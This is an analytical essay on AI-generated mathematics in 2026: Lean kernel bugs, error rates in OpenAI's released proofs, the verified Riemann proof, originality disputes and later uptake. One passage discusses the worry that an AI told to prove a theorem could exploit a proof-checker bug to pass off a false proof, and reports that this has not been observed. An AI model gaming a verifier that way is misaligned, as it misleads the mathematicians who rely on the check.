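In July 2026 such a bug let Lean accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the rule from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, made with AI assistance, on 25 July. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean accepted it only because the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof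 to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

Kumar's code had also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. He compared using one to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

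De Moura replied that the false proof depended on two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that nanoda's had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. The copy of nanoda that accepted the proof was out of date, and a current copy should have rejected it. The episode therefore supports using several checkers, as long as people keep them up to date.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own reliability. If standard set theory is free of contradictions, the checking method cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. This is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The software that turns con-leche into a running program might also have bugs. To reduce that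 risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, so that a false proof would have to get past both versions.

People also worry that an AI system told to prove a theorem might look for a bug in Lean instead. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly do this, but saw no sign of it happening. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. This possibility leaves some doubt about any Lean proof, but much less than about a long argument that only a few people have read.

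### What the October release contained

OpenAI's October release is the best place to look for an error rate, because it was large and the company said how many problems it tried. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and gives most of the other early figures.

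| October release | Number | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 | 6 October |
| Problems with a full or partial solution | 372 | 6 October |
| Manuscripts | 722 | 6 October |
| Problems fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63%, or about 234 | 10 October |
| Problems solved only in special cases | 27%, or about 100 | 10 October |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 10 October |
| Share with a complete Lean proof | 42% | 10 October |
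| Manuscripts with at least some Lean code | about 45% | 12 November |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 | 10 October |
| Others that needed repairs | 14 | 10 October |

The totals have moved a little since then. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine was counting 377 results by 20 November.

A theorem with "some Lean code" has not necessarily been checked by computer. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or roughly one in eight, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for one paper's claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard thinks the company published before it had finished some of the translations into Lean.

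On 12 November, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers had not yet been through all four tests, though he saw no sign that they would fail. McBurnett has since downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they are internally consistent. That leaves the slower job of comparing each formal statement with the problem it is supposed to settle.

### Why the number of problems tried matters

The 372 problems are about 9% of those the model tried, and the full solutions are about 6%. That rate is remarkable because specialists had failed to solve these problems, but a mathematician who gives the model a similar problem should still expect it to fail. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier reported a rate of 45%, so a success rate means little unless we know which problems it covers.

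The number of attempts also affects how many false proofs we should expect. Suppose a model really solves 350 problems, and on 1% of the problems it can't solve, it produces a false proof and marks it as correct. If it tried 400 problems, it failed on 50, and we would expect half a false proof. If it tried 4,000, it failed on 3,650, and we would expect about 37, so roughly one released result in ten would be wrong even though the 1% rate is the same. A Lean check would catch the false proofs, so the number of attempts matters most for papers without one.

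Companies have often not reported the number of attempts, an omission Willison (2026) noticed in OpenAI's ten August results. Tao complains that most public evidence about AI in mathematics has this fault, since people announce successes but not failures. OpenAI did better in October by reporting the number of attempts, although it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

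### How many of the proofs are wrong?

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error, a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse, invalidated an argument in one of the manuscripts withdrawn in October. The other two used a construction that depended on that argument. None of the three had Lean code.

Adding the 14 repairs gives 17 known problems among 722 manuscripts by 10 October, or 2.4%. Leech and colleagues call this normal for research mathematics. But the true rate could be much higher, because this counts only the mistakes people found in the first four days. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could have issues.

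In November, Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. We would expect this if Lean works, but the October withdrawals add little support. A single mistake caused all three, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so even if Lean offered no protection, the mistake would have had about a 55% chance of appearing in a paper without Lean code. Kumar's Collatz proof is also nearly an exception to Aaronson's rule, although it lasted only three days. The main reason to trust a Lean certificate is how the checking works, and the track record so far is consistent with that.

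### The Riemann proof as released

Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as code, explaining that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that it would be "obviously inappropriate" to post such a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". Three days later Alpöge admitted that the page count was a "joke". Landymore reports that the real figure was about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge had let the proof grow after deciding that it couldn't be made readable anyway. Alpöge wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

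Cutts (2026) calculates in *AI is turning math into a science* that just reading the 17 million lines at normal speed would take more than 13 years of full-time work. Even 60,000 pages would be far too many for any journal to referee.

Computers checked the proof within about a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which went through Buzzard's four questions. Experts had vetted the formal statement for Mathlib, so nobody had to trust Anthropic's version of it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted an exported copy of the proof, used so that no malicious code in the original could interfere.

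Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, separately checked all 175,187 files. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that used additional axioms could assume the result it was supposed to prove.

The Association for Human Mathematics made the strongest objection on the day of the announcement, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It wrote that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. It also accused AI companies of using such milestones as publicity, and called for democratic oversight of the companies.

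The association's point about correctness has not held up well. Within a day, people with no ties to Anthropic had confirmed the proof in several ways. If "full certainty" requires more than that, hardly any long human proof has it either. But the association was right that nobody understood the proof, and its concerns about who controls these systems do not depend on whether the theorem is true.

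A human attempt to prove the same hypothesis allows a direct comparison. By coincidence, also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove it. Vakil had planned to wait another year. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours. McBurnett writes that a public project of about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, and that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

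Masullo's draft was far easier to read than Alpöge's code, but it did not prove the theorem. Readability helps people find mistakes but doesn't guarantee that there are none. It would be unfair to judge all human work by one unfinished draft, or all AI work by three withdrawn manuscripts.

### How far has digestion got?

People began trying to understand the Riemann proof at once, and much of this work also used AI. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It comes in a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition, and all six kernels accepted it. More than 99% of the original code was therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had guessed, but even the compact edition is not an explanation of the proof.

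Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), comes closer. It divides the argument into three steps:

1. Define a quantity that measures how far the primes up to x depart from their expected pattern. The proof shows that, over certain long stretches of numbers, suitable combinations of such quantities never rise much above √x. A stretch might run from 10,000 to 1 million, where √x is 1,000, and such stretches occur as far out as one likes.
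2. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would eventually push the quantity above that limit. There can therefore be no zeros on the right.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. With none on the right, there are none on the left, so all of them lie on the line.

Number theorists understand the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which draws on several deep areas of modern number theory. This makes Buzzard's remark more precise. Mathematicians can say why the limit implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't yet have a good explanation of why the limit holds.

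Rubinstein's own guide has the same difficulty. Rubinstein produced its 265 pages with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, aiming for the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses. It does not prove any of the 13 outright, and for now the reader has to rely on the Lean code. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has directed Claude in drafting a shorter, 73-page account, which also states exactly which steps it assumes without proof.

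This is quick progress for ten days, but it is too early to say whether AI will explain proofs as well as it finds them. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed". Models write clean sentences, but they tend to dwell on trivial steps and cover the new ideas too quickly, and they often leave out how a result relates to earlier work.

Tao adds that a proof can be too polished. When a human author finds a step hard, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn to slow down there. If a model makes every step sound equally easy, the text becomes pleasant to read but hard to learn from. So it would be better to test whether readers can explain the argument to someone else afterwards than to rely on their impression that an AI explanation is clear.

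### Which results are wrong, and which are unreadable?

The Riemann proof is an extreme case, even among the results announced that day. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three of them by how well digested they were and puts the Riemann proof last. The top-ranked result is a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. It was written with heavy AI assistance and has both a human-readable paper and a Lean version.

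The table sets these results beside others from 2026.

| Result | Is it correct? | Can people follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Price's solution to an Erdős problem | Yes | Yes, in less than a page |
| Jacobian counterexample | Yes, and anyone can check it quickly | The check is easy, though it does not show how to find such an example |
| October's weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, with a Lean proof | Yes, experts have unpacked it |
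| Other October papers whose main theorem has a Lean proof | Yes, if the formal statement matches the problem | Varies from paper to paper |
| October papers without Lean proofs | Uncertain until someone checks each one | Varies from paper to paper |
| Euler equations | Yes, with a Lean proof | Yes, there is a readable paper |
| Full Riemann hypothesis | Yes, according to several independent checkers | Only in outline |

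The general charge that AI mathematics is wrong fails, most clearly for the famous results, which have been checked the most. It is still reasonable to suspect an error in an AI proof that has neither a Lean check nor an expert willing to vouch for it, and more than half of the October manuscripts came without Lean code. Tao notes that the Erdős database also holds dozens of AI-written submissions, many of them probably correct, that no expert has yet volunteered to verify.

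The charge that the proofs are unreadable is also wrong in general, but it is true of the most important result. OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism and promised better exposition and citations in future releases. In OpenAI's favour, a human editor had already worked on the write-up of the weaker Riemann result, which experts have since explained.

Tao suggests a rule that would show when the full Riemann proof is no longer open to this charge. Under this rule, authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and a proof that no human can properly explain is "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis is proved, but its proof will remain incomplete until someone can explain where the limit in the first step comes from.

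## Are the results original, and do mathematicians build on them?

Many critics who accept that an AI proof is correct say that the model only reassembled ideas from existing papers. Specialists can test this claim for a particular proof by checking where each step came from. Several did so in 2026, and they mostly found old ideas, with something new in one or two places. They disagree about how much credit the new part deserves.

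### An idea about sumsets

Gowers describes the best-documented case in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026). He gave the model questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson about sums of members of a set. For example, adding any two members of {0, 1, 3}, or a member to itself, gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so this set has six sums. The set {0, 1, 2} has only five. Nathanson asked how large the numbers in a set have to be if the set has a given size and a given number of sums.

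For sums of two members, Nathanson had shown that a set of k numbers never needs a member as large as 2^k. After 17 minutes, ChatGPT lowered this limit to a constant multiple of k², which is the best possible apart from the constant. (With k = 30, 2^k is about a billion and k² is 900.) Nathanson's construction in effect contained the powers of 2, which are useful because different pairs have different sums. ChatGPT replaced them with a well-known kind of set that has the same property and much smaller members.

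The harder question was about sums of h members, where h can be any fixed number. The best limit here came from the work of Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, and it was exponential in k. Rajagopal's sets included series such as 0, 1, 4, 16, in which each number after the 1 is four times the one before. There are 35 ways to choose four of these numbers, allowing repeats, but they give only 33 different sums, because 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 and 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. Rajagopal needed a small, predictable number of coincidences like these. But the series grows so fast that its twentieth member is about 69 billion.

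Rajagopal had no idea whether much smaller numbers could produce similar coincidences, and asked through Gowers. ChatGPT started with numbers whose short sums never coincide, then put 0 and four times each number into the set. Each starting number u gives the coincidence u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, and there are few others. The new set has about half as many of these basic coincidences as a series of the same size, which is enough, and its members grow only polynomially.

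The rest of the proof closely follows Rajagopal's. It shows that numbers up to about k^(10h³) are enough, while the true limit is at least about k^h. For h = 3 these bounds are k^270 and k^3, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

Rajagopal called an earlier, smaller improvement by ChatGPT a routine modification of his own work. But he said he would have been very proud to find the idea behind this later one after a week or two of thought, and that as far as he could tell it was "completely original". Few people know the problem better, though he did not report a systematic search of the literature. Gowers judged the result to be on the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He did not find it amazing, because it relied so heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. But it would have been publishable if a person had found it, so he thought it would be wrong to call it slop.

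### The non-sofic group and its sources

Experts traced the August construction of a non-sofic group in more detail. A group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate it. A stricter property, called LEF, requires every finite piece of the group's multiplication table to occur exactly in some finite group. OpenAI's proof centers on a criterion. If a sofic group G contains a certain kind of subgroup J, and a list of conditions holds, then J must be LEF. The model then found a G that meets the conditions and contains such a J that is not LEF, so G cannot be sofic.

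In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026), a group theorist at Cambridge, tested which part of the OpenAI model's proof was new by rebuilding the proof. The model had made its group G from matrices over a Leavitt algebra, an unusual algebraic system. Fournier-Facio kept the criterion but replaced the matrices with standard tools he knew before he saw the proof. He posted the first version on the evening of the announcement. Because he could replace everything except the criterion, he concluded that the criterion was the key novelty.

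The criterion also builds on earlier work, a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. Fournier-Facio thinks that experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the criterion, but might never have thought to state it. There are countless ways to strengthen the earlier theorem, many of them false or useless. A model has the time to "throw things at the wall and see what sticks", as he puts it.

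This supports the critics' description of how the model works but weakens their conclusion. For Bessis, the hard part of Theorem 0.5 was sensing that something like it ought to be true. By that standard, finding the right statement deserves most of the credit, even if the finder tried many wrong ones first. Thom, whose work the proof uses, called it "creative and at the same time elementary", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

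OpenAI claimed in its announcement that the main results on its ten problems had seen no progress "for at least a decade". The papers by Kun and Thom contradict this, and OpenAI removed the claim two days later. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Kun works, stated that the proof relied on two central results by Kun. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the rest.

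Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, made a more serious accusation about a different August result, a new limit on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) says the result deeply impressed him. But OpenAI's paper presents the use of a tool called the Mellin transform as its first innovation, and Miller and a collaborator had published that technique in 2016. Their paper was the first hit in a web search for the obvious terms. OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Miller himself had received no reply by 16 August.

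A third August result, which fits the same pattern, concerns games in which two players share entangled quantum particles, and how fast their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls proving in 2016 that the chance falls at least polynomially and leaving open whether it falls exponentially. The new proof builds on Yuen's paper and overcomes its limitations with techniques that Yuen thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know between them. Yuen had tried GPT 5.5 on the question a month earlier, and it made little progress.

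When a company leaves out citations, it reports its work badly and makes AI results look more original than they are. But those results can still contain something new. Miller complained about one step in a proof, but its conclusion still impressed him, and Fournier-Facio later used the criterion himself.

### The zero-free strip

OpenAI's October proof of the weaker Riemann hypothesis divided opinion in a different way. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the zeta function only in a sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie, and that sliver narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new proof rules them out in a strip of constant width. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that "no one ever imagined [it] would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full hypothesis.

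Leech and colleagues quote this, but they also quote a social media verdict on the proof's originality: "nothing much". That verdict has some merit. The manuscript includes a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

Calegari was judging the theorem, while the cooler remark was about the methods used to prove it. A proof can combine two known methods and still establish a result that nobody thought was within reach, because nobody knew how to make the methods work together. This case is evidence that combining ideas is not easy, though critics who say that AI "only" recombines them tend to assume it is.

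### Why originality is hard to judge

Originality is hard to test partly because human proofs also mostly recombine existing ideas. In May, Gowers observed that when an AI argument looks clever, closer inspection often turns up precedents for it, but that "quite a lot of perfectly good human mathematics" also puts together existing knowledge and techniques. Showing that AI is less original than mathematicians would require searching equally hard for precedents in both kinds of proof, and so far the searches have concentrated on AI proofs.

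Solutions also look easier once someone has found them. Nathanson could have used the more compact set from the start, and Gowers suspects he didn't because the idea becomes obvious only once someone redescribes Nathanson's construction in different terms. Rajagopal likewise says he has good intuition for ChatGPT's sets "in hindsight".

The unit distance conjecture gives a better check on hindsight. Schneier on Security argued that an expert in algebraic number theory who deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. In the remarks that Alon, Bloom and colleagues published on the disproof, the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman says he briefly looked for one and failed. He tried families of number systems whose complexity, or "degree", stays bounded. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, as the successful construction does, but found this "very scary" because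 it often doesn't work out. One short attempt can't refute a claim about what experts would probably do, but it shows that an expert can think of a promising idea and not pursue it because he doubts it will work.

It is also very hard to rule out an unknown source. Miller suspects that OpenAI trained its model on the 2016 paper, and asks how else one could explain the similarity between the passages. The model might have rediscovered the technique independently, as people sometimes do, but an outsider can't tell without knowing the training data and how the model used them. For the August results, OpenAI published chapters in which the model reconstructs how each proof came together. These help readers follow the ideas, and Miller called the document scientifically crucial. But the model wrote these accounts afterwards, and they can leave out where an idea came from.

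The source might not even be public. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts on fluid equations into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. According to an entry in *anaguma's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Buckmaster asked OpenAI's researchers whether the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had trained on those sessions or had access to them. Live Science reported in September, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Readers of the proof cannot check this.

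### How AI and human papers differ

To look beyond single cases, Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared AI and human texts on 11 problems that AI had solved or substantially advanced, including the unit distance conjecture and forced Navier–Stokes blow-up. Ding matched the AI account of each problem with up to five human papers of similar length on the same problem, which gave 31 comparisons.

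Software then scored every text on six features. To measure interest in further questions, for example, Ding trained a program to tell papers that list open problems from ordinary papers by their words and phrases. The program rated how much each text resembled the papers that list open problems. The table gives the average gap between AI and human texts, in units of the normal spread among human papers on the same problem.

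| Emphasis of the text | AI score minus human score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Extending the result to more general cases | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

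The score for connecting fields fits what the experts found. The unit distance disproof brought number theory into geometry, and Yuen recognised techniques from other areas. The low scores for methods and later questions are more worrying, because those parts of a paper help other people build on the results.

But much of the gap may come from the choice of texts. The human papers addressed problems that AI later settled or advanced, so most of them had not settled the problem. A mathematician who has made only partial progress has more reason to discuss limits and remaining questions than one who has solved the problem. A fairer comparison would use human papers that solved famous problems. The choice of texts may also explain some of the gap in methods, because Ding's program learned to separate methods papers from announcements of results, and many AI accounts are announcements. Ding says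 the study measures how texts present research, not how anyone thinks, so it can't show whether AI mathematics is original.

### Who has used the results?

Uptake means that mathematicians with no tie to those who produced a result later use its ideas. It avoids some of the arguments about originality, because if other people need an idea to do something they couldn't do before, the idea was worth having, wherever it came from. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) predicted in October that there would be uptake of ideas from the 372 solved problems. He had "no doubt" that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in the papers would use them to do all sorts of new things.

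The non-sofic group is the best example so far of an AI result that mathematicians have built on. Six days after OpenAI's announcement, Kun and Thom posted a paper that combined the model's criterion with a recent theorem by Thom and a colleague to give a more robust construction. The paper also settled how soficity relates to a weaker version of the property. Kun and Thom had no reason to flatter OpenAI, whose announcement had overlooked their work.

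On 7 October, Harjas Sandhu used AI to adapt another OpenAI construction and obtained a non-sofic group that is also hyperbolic, meaning that its large-scale geometry resembles that of a negatively curved space. *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) presents the result, which MathWorld credits to Sandhu and Thom. The paper's second author worked through the AI's proof to make it readable and cut what was unnecessary. On 30 October, Ersoy's *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) presented infinite groups that are not sofic although every smaller group inside them is. Ersoy draws on the papers by Fournier-Facio and by Kun and Thom, so within three months people were building on work that had itself built on the AI result.

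The zero-free strip also had quick follow-ups. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reuses the original proof's formulas, now taking its conclusion as known. Since there are no zeros with real part above 7/8, we can choose a better value for one of the parameters, which gives a slightly lower limit, and then repeat the process. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the limit from 0.875 to 0.8748867. These gains are tiny, but making them required working with the method.

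By contrast, Cetin Hakimoglu-Brown's *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses only the theorem. The constant in the title is 0 or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The best upper bound that did not depend on OpenAI's result was 0.2, and the paper shows that the zero-free strip would lower it to 0.13963. Hakimoglu-Brown acknowledges not having examined OpenAI's proof. A citation count would treat this paper like the other two, although this one gives no evidence about whether the ideas in the proof are useful.

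| Later work | What it builds on | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fournier-Facio, August | August non-sofic group | The criterion |
| Kun and Thom, August | August non-sofic group | The criterion |
| *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, October | Another OpenAI construction | Several of its ideas, with new proofs |
| Ersoy, October | The follow-ups on non-sofic groups | Their theorems |
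| *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, October | Zero-free strip | The method and the theorem |
| *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant*, October | Zero-free strip | The theorem only |

These examples are enough to refute the claim that nobody can build on AI proofs, but not to show how AI results compare with human ones. They come from only three OpenAI results, two of which received enormous publicity, and most of the October papers are too new and too little read for others to have built on them.

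AI has also made follow-up papers easier to produce. OpenAI's Codex helped to search for the improved limits on the strip, and an AI system found the first version of the hyperbolic group. If models write more and more of the papers that cite other models' work, a rising citation count will be a poorer measure of what people have learned. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to form groups to understand three new results. The groups should help mathematicians understand the results, but their work is weaker evidence of independent interest because OpenAI set them up.

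Rapid progress also makes citations harder to interpret. Six weeks after the October proof, the full Riemann proof made all the improved limits unnecessary. It also showed that the de Bruijn–Newman constant is exactly 0, since mathematicians had already proved that it can't be negative. Citations of the October theorem may now stop for a reason unrelated to the quality of its ideas. The sieve and the way of joining the two methods could still be useful elsewhere, but it may take years to find out.

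### Has AI built a theory?

A criterion that two groups of mathematicians have used is a reusable method, but it is far from a theory. The strongest case that AI has not built a theory starts from the August assessment by Schneier on Security, which called the successes up to then relatively low-hanging fruit because none had needed an extensive new theory.

Working mathematicians reported something similar from daily use. In August, Pixton (2026) wrote in *Large Language Models in Math* that models had trouble with open-ended requests such as "come up with a good formula for X". Such a request has no fixed statement to prove, so the solver has to decide what would make a formula good. Choosing a definition takes the same kind of judgement. Pixton estimated that models sped up his research by at most about 15%.

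Pixton once asked a model to prove a statement by a particular approach, and it produced a four-step argument. The first step contained a small, useful observation that Pixton had missed. The other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. Pixton spent a few days trying to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument. Even one such useful observation was rare. Gowers had said in May that models made useful contributions to his own work but did not yet have "game-changing ideas".

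Several AI proofs may contain original ideas that mathematicians build on. The hyperbolic-group paper takes a theorem from OpenAI's construction, along with a small set of connected notions, including "marked lines", certain triangular relations and an interpolation identity. This is the closest mathematicians have come so far to adopting definitions from an AI proof. But part of the construction has a precedent, since the topologist Ian Agol pointed out that earlier work by Dvir bears on the crucial interpolation argument.

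The October manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is a more ambitious candidate. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The obvious way to extend this to fractions was to find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among them, but nobody managed it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model did not need such a formula, and that its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Combining several new theorems to reach a distant goal looks more like theory-building than a single clever construction does. However, nobody had confirmed the two supporting results by 10 October.

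*Thompson's groups are sofic* (2026) shows how a theory might develop from such material. On 6 October, in a long session with one of the authors, ChatGPT 6 Astra produced the first proof that one of these groups, F, is sofic. The authors then developed a stronger argument that uses the same family of sets and also controls how well finite shuffles imitate the group. This doesn't count as independent uptake, because the same person prompted the model and improved the proof, but it does show that mathematicians learned enough from an AI argument to surpass it within weeks.

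On this evidence, AI has produced methods that other people use, but no broad framework that they have adopted. This is only weak evidence that models can't build one, because the first result in the table is just four months old and human theories usually take much longer to spread. A critic who expects the lack of an adopted framework to last could reasonably predict that now and name a date by which to check.

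The Riemann proof could change the answer if number theorists find a new concept in it and use that concept on other problems. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, compared Alpöge's achievement to taking a book off the shelf of an infinite library, and wrote, "Now that we have the book, we can all try to read it." He agreed with a reader that the comparison gave Alpöge too little credit.

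## Did critics change their standards as results came in?

In August 2025 the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that she was happy to let an AI try her problems, "but only if the results are formally verifiable". Fifteen months later, computers verified an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and De Toffoli and Duede objected in another article that people must be able to understand a proof as well. De Toffoli and Duede had never promised to accept Riehl's standard, so their objection doesn't show that critics changed their standards.

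Published objections can change even if every critic keeps the same standard. Suppose there are 90 critics. Thirty will be impressed when AI solves a research problem, thirty when it proves a famous conjecture, and thirty when it builds a new theory. Once AI solves a research problem, the first thirty stop objecting, and a journalist who wants a critical quote has to ask someone who is waiting for a famous conjecture or a new theory. Once AI proves a famous conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, the journalist can find only people who want a new theory.

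To show that a critic changed their standards, we need two dated statements from them on the same question, one from before a result and one from after it. A changed forecast isn't enough. Someone who thought a famous conjecture would stay unproved until 2040 should admit the mistake if it is proved in 2026, but can keep the same view of what the proof is worth. If a critic has said nothing since a result, we can't tell whether their standards changed.

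### The "AI effect"

For about half a century, people have accused AI's critics of changing their standards whenever machines meet them. In her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. This pattern became known as the AI effect.

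McCorduck's remark is about critics as a group, so it does not show that any one critic changed position. A critic who did change position may have learned something. Before 1997 many people thought that beating the world chess champion would take something like human insight. IBM's Deep Blue then beat Garry Kasparov largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. Someone who decided afterwards that chess was a poor test of intelligence had a good reason, provided they admitted that they used to think otherwise.

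### When the critics were right

In October 2025 OpenAI said that its model GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. *The Verification Problem* (Korbonits, 2026) recounts that the model had instead found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, said so publicly.

The work behind the announcement was useful. According to *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026), the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site when problem 339 struck him as too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper with the answer. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. The announcement wrongly described these as new solutions, when "open" on Bloom's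 site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

Anyone can check the dismissal "It only found an existing answer" by looking for the paper. In this case the papers existed, so the critics were right. By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", and Howlett reports that most of this help was still literature search. Google's Gemini, for example, found a remark in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089 without mentioning Erdős. But in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input, so the dismissal was by then wrong about some results.

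In May, Bloom could apply his test again, this time to the model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The problem was well known, and OpenAI quoted a 2005 book that described it as "possibly the best known" in its field. This time there was no earlier solution to find. Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, credited AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of techniques. He supported OpenAI's claim after opposing its October one because the evidence was different.

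A week later Bloom told Physics World that he knew of no interesting AI result in category theory, a very abstract field. He was explaining that AI does much better in some areas than in others, and an interesting AI theorem in category theory would prove him wrong. The remark could look like a new standard, but he did not use it to take back anything he had said.

By August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes. People who remembered only the October episode had good reason to be wary, but they needed to check the new claims separately.

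### Critics who changed their minds openly

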